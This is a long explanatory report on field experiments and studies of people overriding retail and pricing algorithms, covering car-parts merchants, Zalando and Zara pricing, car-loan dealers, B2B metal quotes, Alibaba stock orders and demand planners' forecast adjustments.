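The explanation's weak point is that nobody randomised motivation, opportunity or ability, and high-margin products differ from the rest in several ways. On average, the system reviewed each of them in 43 stores, compared with 9 for each low-margin product, so the same skill would have produced more profit on them even if merchants had tried equally hard. But the researchers divided each forecast by the number of stores, so scale alone can't explain why forecast errors fell for the high-margin half of the range and, if anything, rose for the low-margin half. Merchants seem to have made better changes to the high-margin products. They may have worked harder on them, as the framework assumes, or they may have known more about them because suppliers talk more about their bestsellers, which would be a difference in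 ability. A chain could find out by offering merchants a bonus for accurate forecasts on a random selection of low-margin parts and checking whether those forecasts improved.

### Why the averages differ

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the two trials. In the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the journal's editors cite the removal trial as evidence that rejecting algorithms can harm performance, and say that the forecast trial challenges the assumption that automation is always preferable. The designs differed in several ways at once:

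| | Removal trial | Forecast trial |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could do | Keep a product that the tool wanted to remove | Raise or lower a demand forecast |
| Who made the final decision | The merchant | The algorithm |
| What the researchers randomised | Stores, within each product | Products |
| Products in the main analysis | 4,397, all flagged as underperforming | 17,476, including the biggest earners |
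| Average effect of merchants on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect on growth products | Gain | Gain |
| Effect on older products | Loss | Gain on high-margin items only |

A larger share of new products in the forecast trial would be the simplest explanation, since merchants did well on new products both times. The numbers rule it out. In the version of the removal trial's analysis that left out products bought together, merchants were ahead by 0.0392 on growth products and behind by 0.0104 on mature ones and 0.0154 on declining ones. Even if all the older products had been mature, merchants would have broken even only with a growth share of

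$$g=\frac{0.0104}{0.0104+0.0392}\approx 21\%$$

The share of growth products was 3% in the forecast trial and probably higher in the removal trial, whose averages imply at least 6%. So if the two studies defined growth in roughly the same way, the mix of new and old products should have made the forecast trial's average worse for merchants.

How much the products earned is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the trials. The tool in the removal trial flagged only underperforming products, while the forecast trial included the bestsellers that produced nearly all of its gain. Merchants in the forecast trial lost money on much of the low-margin half, as they had on older products in the removal trial. Merchants may therefore have been equally good in both trials, and the removal trial may have happened to test them on the products where they do worst.

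The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The regression that considered margin, life cycle and supplier size together points slightly the other way. For established, low-margin products from small suppliers, it showed a small gain from letting merchants intervene, significant at the 10% level. The removal tool also assessed products store by store, so it could have flagged a national bestseller in a town where few people drove the car it fit. Researchers could test the idea better by checking whether merchants lost money specifically on the products in the forecast trial that the algorithm recommended removing from a store.

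The two trials probably took place at the same retailer, but the papers describe their partners only as an automobile replacement parts retailer and a spare parts chain. After the removal trial, George Mason University reported that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working with the same retailer on further experiments.

The time between the trials matters whether or not they took place at the same company. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* was out as a working paper by May 2020, while the forecast trial appeared online in July 2025, in INFORMS's *Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. If it was the same company, its merchants may have learned from the first result that they kept too many old parts, and its software may also have changed. If it was a different company, the merchants, their pay and their stores could all have differed. Store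 ownership alone might matter, since FM magazine describes a car-parts retailer where independent store owners influenced overrides. Comparing the two averages can't separate these possibilities.

The decision was also more one-sided in the removal trial, because merchants could save a product from removal but couldn't remove one that the tool had kept. If a merchant learned that a manufacturer was about to replace a water pump with a new model, in the forecast trial she could lower the forecast for the old pump. In the removal trial she could do nothing unless the tool had already flagged the pump, and then she could only agree. Her only possible mistakes were failing to save a good product and keeping a bad one. Separating the upward from the downward changes in the forecast trial would show how much of its gain came from bad news that merchants in the removal trial couldn't have used.

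Finally, merchants changed an output in one trial and an input in the other, which could reverse the result even if they had the same information. Take the part that costs £40, sells for £70 and costs £10 a year to hold. Suppose the software predicts yearly sales of 0.25 in each of 40 city stores and 0.10 in each of 60 rural ones. Both figures are below the one-third of a sale per year needed to cover the holding cost, so it recommends removing the part from all 100 stores. The supplier correctly tells the merchant that demand will be 50% higher than the software predicts.

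If she can change the forecast, the expected sales rise to 0.375 in the city and 0.15 in the country. The algorithm keeps the part in the 40 city stores and removes it from the rest. The chain earns

$$40\times(0.375\times £30-£10)=£50$$

If she can only accept or reject the removal, she may well reject it everywhere, because she knows that the forecast was too low. The city stores still earn £50, but the rural ones lose

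$$60\times(£10-0.15\times £30)=£330$$

which leaves the chain £280 worse off than if it had ignored her. Her information was right and the software was wrong, but she didn't work out in which stores the difference was large enough to matter. A merchant who handles thousands of parts can hardly do that by hand.

Something like this may have happened in the removal trial. After that trial, George Mason University suggested that buyers might choose which products to carry and let the algorithm distribute them among stores. This would use the buyers' knowledge in a similar way. But the forecast trial doesn't prove that changing inputs works better than changing outputs, because its merchants changed only inputs. It also shows that input changes can lose money, as they did on many low-margin products. An error in a merchant's forecast affects every store the algorithm supplies.

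A single trial could isolate the effect of using merchants' judgement as an input to the algorithm rather than to override its output. The chain would ask merchants for a revised forecast and a final decision on every flagged product, then choose at random whether to feed the forecast to the algorithm or carry out the decision. The merchants, their information and the products would be the same in both groups, so any difference in profit would come from how the chain used their judgement.

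## Did overrides of prices and stock orders help at other firms?

In both car-parts trials, merchants' decisions raised profit on some products and lowered it on others. A company that could predict which products would benefit could keep the gains and avoid most of the losses. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, has tried this with prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, covering about 700,000 products in total, in which Zalando blocked its managers' price changes on randomly chosen products.

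### Blocking managers' discounts

Zalando's software sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Every week it forecasts demand at 15 discount levels, then looks for the discounts that earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. A category manager, who might look after only men's outdoor sportswear, can increase any of these discounts but can't reduce them. Pricing managers in each country approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only the overall level of discounts.

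Managers set about 7% of daily prices. Those prices accounted for 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, so they earned less than half the company's average profit per euro of sales. Managers may have picked products that were already selling badly, though, so the lower profit alone doesn't show that the discounts were mistakes.

For each proposed change, Zalando forecast the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Huelden and colleagues ranked the changes by the difference. The smaller experiment, with about 33,000 products in 12 countries, used only the worse-ranked half, because the company thought those changes were the least risky to block. For 15 days, Zalando blocked them in some groups of similar products and allowed them in others. It kept similar products together because a shopper who finds one dress too expensive may buy a similar one instead. The managers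 didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to work differently.

The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. It blocked every change in the treated groups, whatever its rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had wanted to discount further.

| Changes blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
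| Smaller experiment: worse-ranked half | +30% | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Larger experiment: all | +14% | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: worse-ranked half | +14% | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: better-ranked half | +14% | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |

In the smaller experiment, the managers' discounts clearly cost Zalando money. Without them, it sold far less but made much more profit. The 236.5% increase in profit makes the loss sound bigger than it was, however, because it is measured against a small total. Under the managers' prices, some of these products made a profit and others made a loss. The ranking also worked within this group, with blocking the discounts gaining 58% less on the better-ranked products than on the worse-ranked ones.

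In the larger experiment, blocking the better-ranked changes cut profit by about a third, so those discounts had been helping. Blocking the worse-ranked ones seems to have raised profit, but the increase could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small. The estimated effect was also much smaller than in the first trial, perhaps because the discounts were smaller. Blocking them raised prices by 14%, compared with 30% in the first trial.

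The average effect of all the changes is also uncertain. A simple comparison during the larger experiment suggests that blocking them cut profit by 30%, but the blocked products had already been earning 22% less. Adjusting for that gap reduces the estimate to 12.7%. Across the whole range, where managers had changed only about 7% of prices, blocking had no significant effect on profit. The algorithm also seems to have lowered other prices very slightly to compensate for the missing discounts.

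A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price in January may need an even bigger discount in March. Both experiments lasted only two weeks, which was too short to record these later discounts, so blocking could have looked more profitable than it was.

Zalando's forecasts can favour a manager's price over the one the software chose. Huelden and colleagues think that safety limits explain this. Zalando caps the discount and the weekly change in price so that an unreliable forecast can't cause a drastic cut. Suppose the forecast favours 50% off a coat, but the limits allow only 30% this week. A manager can still set 50%. Her override then makes money because the limit stopped the software from choosing that price, even if she knows nothing about coats that the software doesn't. Her agreement with the forecast does provide a second opinion, which makes a drastic cut less risky. So the gain from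 good overrides at Zalando isn't clear evidence that managers have information the software lacks.

The managers' bad overrides probably came largely from setting the same discount in every country, while the algorithm varied it. If a coat sells badly in Italy but well in Sweden, taking 40% off everywhere clears the Italian stock but loses revenue on Swedish coats that would have sold for more. Blocking the managers' changes did increase the differences in discounts between countries. Like the car-parts merchants who saved a product from removal in every store, a manager can be right that something needs to change but apply the change too widely.

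### Selling out instead of earning more

Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, could choose a higher or lower price than their software recommended, and they mostly chose a lower one. Zara holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and in 2008 it tested a tool that recommends the markdowns expected to bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the tool gradually elsewhere but left the final decision to each country's manager. Because managers' bonuses rose with revenue, the company assumed they would follow the recommendations.

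Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined seven Zara clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. In the first, managers followed 61.0% of price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchisees did. The franchise managers set a lower price than recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Across all countries, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by nearly 20%.

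Before they had the tool, managers divided a product group's remaining stock by its current weekly sales to see how long it would last. If the stock would outlast the clearance sale, they cut the price. They also liked to merge groups with different prices, which left them fewer decisions to make. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

Selling all the stock can bring in less money than leaving some unsold. Suppose a retailer has 100 jackets left in one country. At €50 each, it will sell 70 by the end of the sale, for €3,500. At €30, it will sell all 100, for €3,000. A manager who wants to clear the stock chooses €30 and loses €500, plus whatever the 30 leftover jackets would have brought in after the sale.

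Managers seem to have kept thinking this way. They were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sale. Each extra price group made departures 2.6 percentage points more likely in countries where Zara owned the stores, but 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries, where managers may have been happier to leave complicated decisions to the software.

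A premature markdown is hard to correct at Zara. Prices can't go back up during the sale, and once two product groups reach the same price, they have to be priced the same until the sale ends. A manager who cuts jackets to €30 in the second week therefore limits what the tool can recommend in the sixth.

These results are observational, so they fit the idea that managers cared too much about stock but can't prove it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also did not measure how much money each override gained or lost. Some of the lower prices may have been right, for example because a manager knew about a local holiday. The evidence that the overrides lost revenue overall comes largely from the pilot.

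Zara responded by changing what managers saw on their screens. The new tool's interface was based on the old reports, which showed stock and speed of sale. In summer 2011 the company added a revenue measure, which divided takings in the clearance sale so far by what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed recommendations. In summer 2012 the company also showed each manager her own figure from the same week a year earlier. Without that comparison, a manager with a score of 43 couldn't tell whether it was good. If last year's score was 48, she could now see that she was behind.

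After the second change, franchise managers followed recommendations 9 to 10 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The rate rose by about 15 points among the quarter of managers who had previously followed recommendations least, and fell by about 5 among the quarter who had followed them most. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, since people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

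Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no group without the change for comparison. Managers of its own stores had also helped design the new screens. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore call these results preliminary. Revenue relative to stock was higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, which is consistent with the pilot, but many other things could have changed in three years. Even after the changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

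### Prices that salespeople negotiate

Salespeople who negotiate with customers can learn much more about what each one will pay than a Zara manager, who never meets the buyer. Some of the best evidence that this knowledge can be valuable comes from car loans. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin studied more than two million applications that an American lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender gave the car dealer an interest rate, and the dealer could quote the customer a different one within limits. If the customer's rate was higher, the dealer kept the difference.

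Dealers changed the rate on about 60% of the loans that the car manufacturer didn't subsidize, and raised it more than twice as often as they lowered it. The lender earned an average of $2,888 per approved application. Phillips and colleagues estimate that it would have earned $2,632, or 9% less, if every customer had received the lender's own rate. When they instead estimated the rates from the details of each loan, leaving out the dealer's adjustment, the average was $2,562, or 11% less than the lender actually earned.

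Almost all of this gain came from the safest borrowers. Dealers raised these borrowers' rates by an average of 14%, and without those changes the lender would have earned 14% less from them. Dealers lowered rates for the riskiest borrowers, which seems to have cost the lender about 2% of its profit on that group. Dealers had less reason to worry about default because the lender bore the risk.

The dealers were improving on rates that the lender had set rather badly. Phillips and colleagues used the earlier part of the data to estimate how customers respond to rates, then calculated the most profitable rate for each loan in the last 12 months. The lender earned $2,626 per application in that period. With the calculated rates and no negotiation, it would have earned an estimated $3,150, or 20% more. Adding the dealers' usual adjustments, which were worth hundreds of dollars on top of the old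 rates, would have raised this by only $17, to $3,167.

That last figure is less certain than it looks, because the calculation assumes that dealers would have made the same adjustments if they had received different rates, and they probably wouldn't have. All of these figures depend on a statistical model of how borrowers would have responded to rates they never saw, and none comes from an experiment.

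The lender also gained by charging more to people who were willing to pay it. Phillips and colleagues note that customers have brought class actions against car lenders, claiming that discretion led to discrimination against women or minorities. Such overrides would count as a success if profit were the only measure.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) found in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* that salespeople can also be inconsistent. They studied an American company that sells metal to small industrial firms. The company has no catalogue, and its prices depend on the order and the client. For each of the 17 salespeople, they built a model that used her past prices to predict the profit margin she would set, based on details such as the weight of the order, the cost of the metal and the client's buying history. The model had no data on whether clients had accepted those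 past prices, so it couldn't identify which had been good and could only apply her usual rules more consistently than she did.

In an eight-day experiment with 2,075 quotes, a salesperson first entered her own price. For a random 58% of the quotes, she then received an email with her model's price, which she could accept or ignore. For the rest, the email only asked her to confirm or edit her own price. Showing her the model's price raised profit by $10.95 per item quoted, or 11%, because clients accepted more quotes. The average profit on an accepted quote hardly changed.

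Salespeople made little use of the recommendations. They moved their price towards the model's on 19% of items when they could see it and on 14% when they couldn't. Oddly, clients also accepted more of the prices that the salespeople had left alone, at 52% in the group with recommendations and 45% in the other. Clients usually accept or reject a whole quote, so a lower price on one item may have helped to sell the others. But the experiment was short, and luck may have contributed to the 11%.

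A short trial can also miss the effects of discretion entirely. When a pharmacy chain gave local managers control over prices, the managers didn't start using it until two months later, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also estimated what would have happened if salespeople had been unable to ignore the model, using a model of client demand and 11,621 quotes from a different period. Using the pricing models' prices for every quote would have raised expected profit by 4.9%. Using a second algorithm to choose between the salesperson and her model for each quote would have raised it by 7.8%. This algorithm assigned 68% of the quotes to the pricing models and the rest to salespeople.

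The salespeople tended to do better on quotes with several items and on those with an unusually high or low weight or cost per pound. A model built from past prices has few similar cases to use when an order is unusual, but a salesperson can ask what the metal is for or notice on the phone that the client needs it urgently.

The experiment suggests that salespeople may have used such knowledge. When they saw the model recommend a lower price and raised theirs instead, clients accepted 52% of the prices, compared with 26% when salespeople made similar increases without seeing a recommendation. Someone who knowingly contradicts the model may have a good reason. But this is weak evidence, because each group had only about 40 such items and the salespeople chose them.

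### Stock orders that buyers could not change

Buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used to receive recommended stock orders that they could ignore. The company then developed a system whose orders were final. *AI vs. human buyers* (2023), by Jiaxi Liu and colleagues, reports that the new algorithms ran out of stock less often than human buyers while holding less stock. Achieving both is more impressive than achieving either alone, because a buyer can always avoid running out by keeping a huge stock, or keep stock low by running out.

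The main comparison took place at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket, from August 2020 to November 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting supplies. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, human buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms but still ran out more often, because suppliers took longer to deliver large orders when every retailer wanted more.

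Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of a supplier that takes 30% longer to deliver an order of twice the normal size and delivers 20% less than the retailer ordered. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of soap a week, has 100 left, and normally receives its full order after seven days. If it orders 100, they arrive just as the shelf empties. If the buyer panics and orders 200, the delivery takes about nine days and contains only 160 packs. The shop has no soap for two days, then has more than it needs for the following week. The buyer may have been right that demand was about to rise, but she didn't account for how her larger order would affect the supplier.

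One algorithm that Alibaba tested estimated this effect before placing an order. The researchers calculate that, for products with daily sales of $10 million, it could add $31 million a year to profit, or roughly 0.8% of annual sales. A simpler algorithm, which used signals such as page views and social media trends, could add $19 million, or roughly 0.5%.

These gains don't isolate the effect of banning overrides. Alibaba also changed the software, and better recommendations might have helped even if buyers could still overrule them. A cleaner test would give all buyers the new recommendations and make them binding for a random half of the products.

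The algorithms did best on slow-moving products. Xin contrasts toilet brushes, which sell occasionally, with toilet paper, which sells every day. Before the change, a single buyer at Tmall Mart could be responsible for thousands of products, many of which rarely sold but still took up her time. Afterwards, buyers had 70% fewer products to manage, which could improve their decisions on the rest.

People still had work that the system couldn't do. Suppliers sometimes share inside information with a buyer, as they do with car-parts merchants. Products with frequent promotions also need someone to coordinate orders with the marketing department, because a sudden price cut will make any order based on the old price too small.

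### How overrides affect what an algorithm learns

An override can also distort recommendations long after the sale, because pricing software learns from past prices and sales. With the car loans, for example, there might be two kinds of borrower, keen and reluctant. At a rate of 6%, 95% of the keen ones and 75% of the reluctant ones would take the loan. At 9%, both figures would fall by 15 percentage points, to 80% and 60%. A skilled dealer charges the keen borrowers 9% and the reluctant ones 6%. In the lender's records, 80% of people then accepted the higher rate and only 75% accepted the lower one. Software without data on who was keen will wrongly estimate that raising the rate doesn't reduce the share of people who accept.

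Phillips and colleagues found this problem in the real data. A simple model implied that a 10% increase in the interest rate would reduce the number of the safest borrowers taking a loan by about 4%. After they corrected for the dealers' behaviour, the estimate rose to 11%. A lender that relied on the simple model to maximise profit would have set rates averaging about 30%, whereas the corrected model put the most profitable rates at about 7.7% on average.

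They made the correction using average rates on similar loans in other regions, which don't depend on how keen a particular customer is. The same correction made no significant difference at an online lender whose staff couldn't adjust rates. This supports the idea that the dealers' private information had caused the problem.

Discounts can bias an algorithm in the same direction. If fashion managers cut prices mainly on clothes they expect to fail, the records will contain many deep discounts with disappointing sales. Software that doesn't account for this will underestimate how much discounts increase sales, especially if the managers are good at spotting failures, and may recommend prices that are too high. Managers would then have good reason to override it more often, which would add more misleading records.

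Overrides can also supply information that the algorithm would never have produced. Zalando has little price and sales data for most products, and its safety limits stop the algorithm from making drastic price changes. If the software has never taken 50% off a certain kind of coat, its sales forecast at that discount is partly a guess. A manager who sets that discount gives the company actual sales data. The company still has to separate the effect of the discount from the effect of whatever led her to choose that coat.

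Blocking some of her changes at random, as Zalando did, solves this problem. The same experiment then measures both whether her overrides make money and how customers respond to price. To use the results, the company has to record the algorithm's recommendation, the manager's proposed price and the price customers saw.

Alibaba's software needs similar variety in its orders. If buyers always ordered the usual quantity, nobody could estimate from the records how much longer a double order takes to arrive. Panicking buyers place many double orders, but they do so when other retailers are doing the same. The crisis itself causes some of the delay, so the software could overestimate how much a large order would slow delivery in a normal month.

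The metals retailer's models are trained on the salespeople's prices rather than on clients' responses, so they can repeat a salesperson's regular mistakes. For example, clients tended to pay lower margins when they dealt with their usual salesperson. If she sets those margins too low, the model trained on her prices will too. Retraining it could become harder after the company automates most quotes, because the new human prices would come mainly from the unusual orders that the software passed on to her.

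## Do planners' changes to demand forecasts make them more accurate?

Researchers who compare forecasts with later demand at several companies typically find that only about half of planners' changes make a forecast more accurate. In these studies, software at manufacturers and retailers forecasts each product's sales every day, week or month. Planners then raise or lower some of the forecasts, often after meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production.

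### How to score a change

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 600 units to 650. If customers then buy 580, the forecast misses by 70 units instead of 20. The table adds three levels of demand.

| Actual demand | Software's error (forecast 600) | Planner's error (forecast 650) | Forecast value added |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
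| 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 610 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 630 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 660 | 60 | 10 | +50 |

*FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines forecast value added as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that comes from a particular step or person. Here it is the software's error minus the planner's. The planner was right to adjust the forecast upward in three of the four cases, but this reduced the error in only two, because the planner's forecast is closer only when demand is above 625, the midpoint between the two forecasts. On average, the change increased the error by 5 units.

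Companies usually make this calculation with percentage errors. They also compare the software with a "naive" forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last period's. In a made-up example from Gilliland, the naive forecast has an average error of 50%, the software 40% and the planners 42%, so the software adds 10 points of value and the planners take away 2. At Newell Rubbermaid, the software added 5 points and people's changes took away 2. Gilliland warns that such small differences can be due to chance.

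### What planners did at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts at a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising one.

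*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detailed figures. A change counts as large if it was bigger, in percentage terms, than the typical change in the same direction. The errors below are percentages of actual demand, and the means leave out the most extreme 2%.

| | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
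|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manufacturers' increases | 55% | 74% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers' cuts | 63% | 79% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer's increases | 36% | 61% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer's cuts | 77% | 82% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because some of the raised forecasts were far too high. The raised forecasts had a mean error of 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.8% the manufacturers would have got by assuming that each month's sales would equal the previous month's.

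Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners often weren't trying to predict the most likely demand, which may help explain why their increases look so bad. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because a stock of 550 would be enough in all but the most extreme cases. This can make sense if running out costs more than leftover stock. But the planners called the result a forecast, so a colleague could easily have mistaken 550 for expected sales. They had also never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

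### Why large changes do better than small ones

A planner who makes a large change will look foolish if it goes wrong, so she probably needs a good reason to make one. Fildes and Goodwin think this explains why large changes did better. A small change may mean that she has heard something but doesn't trust it, or that she wants to show she is doing her job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, because later they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

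The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic required its salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast. A manager later replaced this requirement with a challenge to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. Gilliland reports that the salespeople then made fewer frivolous changes.

People are also good at finding explanations for random movements in sales. A planner may decide that sales jumped before a price rise because customers were stocking up, and that they didn't jump before the previous year's price rise because interest rates were high. Each explanation gives her a reason to change the next forecast, even if both results were random.

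A small change can't do much damage, but making it takes time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time.

### Why cuts do better than increases

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor record of upward changes to forecasts. Planners expect too much from promotions and price cuts, and colleagues in sales and marketing encourage this optimism.

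Optimism can make planners' increases less accurate and their cuts more reliable. Suppose a planner always overestimates demand by 10 units. If the software forecasts 100 and she has heard nothing unusual, she raises the forecast to 110 for no good reason. She cuts it to 95 only if her information points to 85, so a cut usually means that she has real news, such as the loss of a large customer. If the news is right, her cut always reduces the error, because it moves the forecast in the right direction without going too far.

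The manufacturers' records fit this account. Fildes and colleagues found that 46.5% of cuts were in the right direction but too small, compared with 33.6% of increases. Another 28.3% of cuts and 34.4% of increases were in the wrong direction. Planners did tend to raise the right forecasts, since the median one had been about 10% too low, but they raised it too far and left it about 9% too high.

Bad timing doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. If promotions had merely taken effect a month late, a planner who wrongly raised a forecast in May should usually have been right to raise it in June. But when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast just after a change in the wrong direction, 43.3% of those increases were wrong too.

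Targets for avoiding shortages may also push forecasts up, even when planners are trying to predict demand. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) ran an experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the company had a high target. The target should affect how much stock a company orders, but it doesn't affect how much customers want.

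Measuring errors as a percentage of actual demand exaggerates how much worse increases are than cuts. If the forecast is 200 and demand is 50, the error is 300%. If the forecast is 50 and demand is 200, it is only 75%. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, so a very bad increase raises the average error far more than a very bad cut. Counting how often planners changed the forecast in the right direction avoids this problem. Cuts were still right more often, but at the manufacturers the gap was only 5 to 8 percentage points.

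### Counting the same promotion twice

The software at the four companies mostly extrapolated from past sales, so someone had to add the effect of a coming promotion by hand. Newer systems often include promotions in their forecasts. For example, the software might forecast sales of 100 packs of coffee in a normal week and 150 in a discount week. A planner who knows that discounts raise sales by half, but doesn't realise that the forecast already includes this, will raise the 150 to 225.

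Khosrowabadi and colleagues studied such a system at a European grocer, where planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average. Only half of the changes helped, and planners overcompensated for discounts and weather. The data covered daily forecasts for individual products in individual stores in 2019. Planners changed about 5% of these forecasts, which would be roughly 1.5 million. According to KLU, they were more likely to change forecasts for very expensive products.

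Planners at the grocer often made large increases, such as doubling the forecast for one product in one store on one day, and these were often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate, so a large change was a sign of good information only if it was a cut. At the manufacturers, large increases had at least usually gone in the right direction. Perhaps planners need less confidence to double a single store's forecast for one product than to defend a large increase in front of a committee.

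Double counting can be harder to spot when the software or a company's records give only an average effect. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal describe a company whose promotions raise sales by 50% on average in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. A planner hears that the next promotion will feature a celebrity and predicts an 80% increase. But some of the earlier promotions may have featured celebrities too, in which case the 50% already includes part of that effect.

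The latest promotion can mislead planners in a similar way. If 19 promotions raised sales by an average of 50% and the twentieth raised them by 80%, the new average is 51.5%. A planner who remembers the twentieth promotion most clearly may predict an increase much closer to 80%. In two experiments, Fildes and colleagues gave forecasters the average effect along with other details that had little or no known predictive value, and these details distracted them from the average.

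### Do the results hold elsewhere?

In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) examined six datasets from different industries and again found that only about half of the adjusted forecasts became more accurate. In their full analysis of about 147,000 forecasts, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while cuts, especially large ones, typically improved it.

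Fahimnia and colleagues report that the share of changes that improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. "About half" is therefore a poor prediction for any particular company, which would do better to measure how often its own planners' changes improve forecasts.

The 2025 analysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond more to irrelevant or less informative cues. For example, Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention that a large error in the previous forecast might prompt a change. These findings weaken the usual argument for letting people change forecasts, though the car-parts merchants show that some people have useful private information. Not all planners are optimistic either, as those McKinley and colleagues studied consistently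 lowered forecasts that were too high.

### New products and distant forecasts

All of these comparisons use changes that planners chose to make. Revilla and colleagues instead randomised how much people contributed to forecasts for 1,888 products that a multinational consumer goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. The software alone forecast 873 of them. For another 746, the company's forecasters could intervene at the two main steps of a six-step process. For the remaining 269, they took part in all six steps, including checking the data, allowing for promotions and reviewing the final figures.

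The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand. "New" products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Products and forecast horizon | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

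Full involvement by planners halved the error in forecasts for established products 13 weeks ahead, but more than doubled it for new products both two and 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, a little planner input was better than none, but full involvement was no better than using the software's forecasts unchanged.

Revilla and colleagues suggest that people tend to mistake random variation for meaningful change when they forecast the near future. When they forecast further ahead, they pay more attention to the usual level of sales and can use what they know about plans that will change it. New products have no usual level of sales to refer to, but the software can still look for patterns in the sales of related products.

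In the car-parts trials, by contrast, merchants did particularly well with new products. This may be because they could leave a forecast alone when they had nothing to add, while the full-involvement group had to work on every step for every product. The merchants could also learn from suppliers what dealers had been buying, whereas perhaps nobody had equally good information about a new shampoo.

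The Chinese result is also based on few products. About 27% of the products sampled were new, so the full-involvement group probably had only about 70 new products. The experiment ran for 50 weeks, but the analysis used only the final week's results, from April 2020. The early months of the pandemic may have been an unusual time to compare people with software trained on past sales.

### What "about half improved" means

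If half of planners' changes make the forecast more accurate, that is weak evidence that planners know something, because a planner who tossed a coin to decide between raising and cutting the forecast would help less than half the time. She would choose the right direction in half of the cases, but in some of those she would go so far past the true figure that the forecast got worse.

It also doesn't mean that the gains and losses cancel out, because they can differ in size. The manufacturers' increases are a good example. Fildes and colleagues found that 33.6% stopped short of the true figure, and all of these helped. Another 32.0% went past it, and the median change in error among them was a reduction of one point, so at least half of these helped too. That makes about half of all increases, or slightly more. Yet the increases that stopped short reduced the error by only 16 points on average,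 while those in the wrong direction added 44. The average effect on the error was roughly

$$0.336\times(-16)+0.320\times 8+0.344\times 44\approx +12\text{ points}$$

The same calculation for cuts gives

$$0.465\times(-47)+0.252\times(-15)+0.283\times 11\approx -23\text{ points}$$

These figures differ slightly from the changes in the earlier table, probably because the table leaves out extreme errors.

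Across increases and cuts together, the manufacturers' planners reduced the mean error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin say that if the planners had been allowed only to make cuts, their changes would have reduced it by more than 20. That figure seems to be the average over the cuts alone. There were 3,392 cuts and 4,013 increases, so across all the forecasts that planners had changed, the reduction would have been about

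$$\frac{3{,}392\times 20.3}{3{,}392+4{,}013}\approx 9.3\text{ points}$$

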